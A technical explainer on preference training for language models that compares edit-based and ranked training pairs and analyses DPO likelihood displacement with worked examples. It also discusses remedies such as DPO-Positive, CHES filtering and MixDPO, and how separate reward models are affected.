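The table gives Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise wins. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons. People made 263 comparisons, and a GPT-4 judge made 2,898.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Rating by people | Rating by GPT-4 |
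|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two responses ranked by annotators | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Successive edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

With human judges, successive edits beat ordinary ranking by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73 percent of comparisons. Their lead over full rewrites is only 22 points, or 53 percent, and is not statistically significant. With equal numbers of pairs, human judgments slightly favoured successive edits, while GPT-4's slightly favoured full rewrites. The experiment supports revising responses over ranking them, but doesn't show that successive edits are better than full rewrites.

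The policies trained on edited pairs had first learned to imitate the final rewrites, a stage the ranking condition didn't include. Imitation alone left the rating almost unchanged at 1377, so it probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. CH-Wang and colleagues also chose the best of four losses for each kind of pair, which was APO-down for all the edited pairs and DPO for the ranked ones. When they used DPO on successive edits, training sometimes collapsed.

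### How a chosen response loses probability

DPO can reduce its loss while making the chosen response less probable. Suppose a policy initially gives the chosen answer, L[-1], a probability of 0.2 and the rejected answer, L[0], a probability of 0.8. After some training, both have a probability of 0.1. With β = 1, the chosen score is log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 and the rejected score is log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08. The gap between the scores has grown from 0 to 1.39, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22. The other 0.8 of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair.

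In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes", but some went to words with the opposite meaning.

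A toy model shows how this happens. It has three words, each with a fixed number, and it computes another number, h, from the prompt. A word's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its number times h, so all three words are equally likely at h = 0. The number for "No" is 1 and the number for "Never" is 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction of the difference between their numbers, 1 − 2 = −1, so h decreases.

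| Word | Number | Probability at h = 0 | Probability at h = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| No (chosen) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

"No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has taken most of the probability. "No" and "Never" both express denial, so training can separate them here only by moving away from denial. In a real model, each token has a vector of many numbers instead of a single number. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability tends to fall more when its vector points in a similar direction to the rejected token's.

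In longer responses, the words before an edit are the same in both versions, so their contributions cancel. The shared words after the edit follow different contexts, and training makes them more probable after L[-1] and less probable after L[0]. The model represents those two contexts almost identically, so lowering the words' probability in one can also lower it in the other.

Pal and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), had suggested a small edit distance as a cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different degrees of similarity. Edit distance did not predict which sets lowered the chosen responses' probability. A measure based on the model's internal representations did:

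CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

H is the sum of the model's internal representations over a response's tokens, and a higher score predicts more displacement. If the two responses' sums have equal magnitude, the score can't exceed 0, the score for identical responses. A small edit that leaves the length unchanged should therefore score close to that maximum. But UltraFeedback's pairs were not made by editing, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly deliberate edits cause displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also notes that studies attributing displacement to similar pairs have measured similarity in different ways.

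Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts after safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained models to prefer refusals. In over 70 percent of pairs, both responses were refusals, so the label showed only which refusal was better. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. A teacher that polishes the wording of refusals would also produce pairs in which both responses are refusals.

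### Remedies

A common remedy adds an imitation term to the loss, so that training also raises the chosen response's probability directly. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, applies a penalty only when that probability falls below its starting value. It replaces the gap in the DPO loss with

gap − βλ × max(0, log(π_ref(chosen) / π(chosen)))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the Python example, the chosen probability has halved, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 5 × 0.69 = 3.47. The adjusted gap is −2.08, and the loss is 2.20 instead of 0.22. Training that had started at 0.69 would no longer benefit from moving in this direction.

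In DPO, the push on both responses fades once the gap between their scores is large, even if the gap grew only because the rejected response became improbable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly notes that driving the rejected response's probability to zero minimizes the loss whatever happens to the chosen one. In APO-zero, by contrast, the push on the chosen response depends only on its own score, which may be why APO-zero succeeded on CLAIR's pairs where DPO did not. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that DPO raised the scores early in training, as APO-zero does, and later lowered them, as APO-down does.

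Developers can also remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more. With edited data, this filter might discard the close pairs that the teacher was asked to make.

These remedies can make results worse on ordinary data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using UltraFeedback and Llama-3-8B. Plain DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 4.5 percent for DPO-Positive, 4.3 percent for DPO with an imitation term, and 8.1 percent after removing a tenth of the pairs by CHES score. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has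 worked well.

### Why a separate reward model escapes

A reward model's scores are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1, so training can lower the scores of both the L[-1] and L[0] answers without raising any other answer's score. The reward model also doesn't generate responses, so a low score for a good answer does not make any model less likely to produce it.

The protection is incomplete, because the failure in the toy example can also occur with scores. Suppose a reward model multiplies each word's number by a single weight that starts at 0. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the weight to −1, and the scores become 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". No probability has been lost, but the reward model now ranks "Yes" first, and reinforcement learning would push a policy towards that answer. Pairs that rank "No" above "Yes" can correct this if the reward model has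 more than one feature. A developer can also test the reward model for such mistakes before training a policy on it.

If a policy collapses when trained with DPO on edited pairs, that is therefore only weak evidence against using such pairs to train reward models. Good DPO results are also uncertain evidence for using them, because the policy may have improved partly by copying the teacher's improvements.

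### Small margins and close texts

Pang and colleagues studied how DPO is affected by the quality margin between paired responses, which they measured as the gap between the two UltraFeedback ratings. About half of the pairs have a gap below 1 on a 10-point scale. They divided the dataset into three groups by gap and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The resulting policies got worse as the gap shrank.

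Their method, MixDPO, trains on the pairs in order from the largest gap to the smallest. It uses DPO for most of them and switches to imitating the chosen response for the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4 percent with DPO to 14.4 percent with MixDPO, and Mistral-7B's rose from 5.1 to 7.7 percent. But Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4 to 16.6 percent, and raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 lowered its AlpacaEval 2 rate to 6.5 percent, below plain DPO.

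Pang and colleagues attribute the trouble with small rating gaps to likelihood displacement, but unreliable labels are an equally good explanation. They describe 0.5 as the smallest gap between ratings, so the pairs below the cutoff appear to be ties, as all five of their published examples are. The label on a tied pair is close to arbitrary. Imitating the preferred response avoids this problem because it doesn't require the other response to be worse.

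The published ties also show that two answers can have a small margin without similar wording. In one tie, the user asks, "Hello! How have you been?" One answer explains that an AI has no feelings, and the other is "I'm doing well, thank you for asking!" Both are rated 7, though they share few words. In another tie, the two sentences differ only in "into" and "to".

Across UltraFeedback, pairs with larger rating gaps tended to be slightly closer in meaning, as measured by the distance between their embeddings from a separate model, so selecting pairs with large gaps would not remove the most similar ones. When Pang and colleagues used this distance instead of the rating gap to decide which pairs were difficult, the win rate was 8.8 percent, though they also used a lower learning rate. Their results are a reason to drop or relabel edits that barely improve a response, but not short edits that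 correct a serious error.
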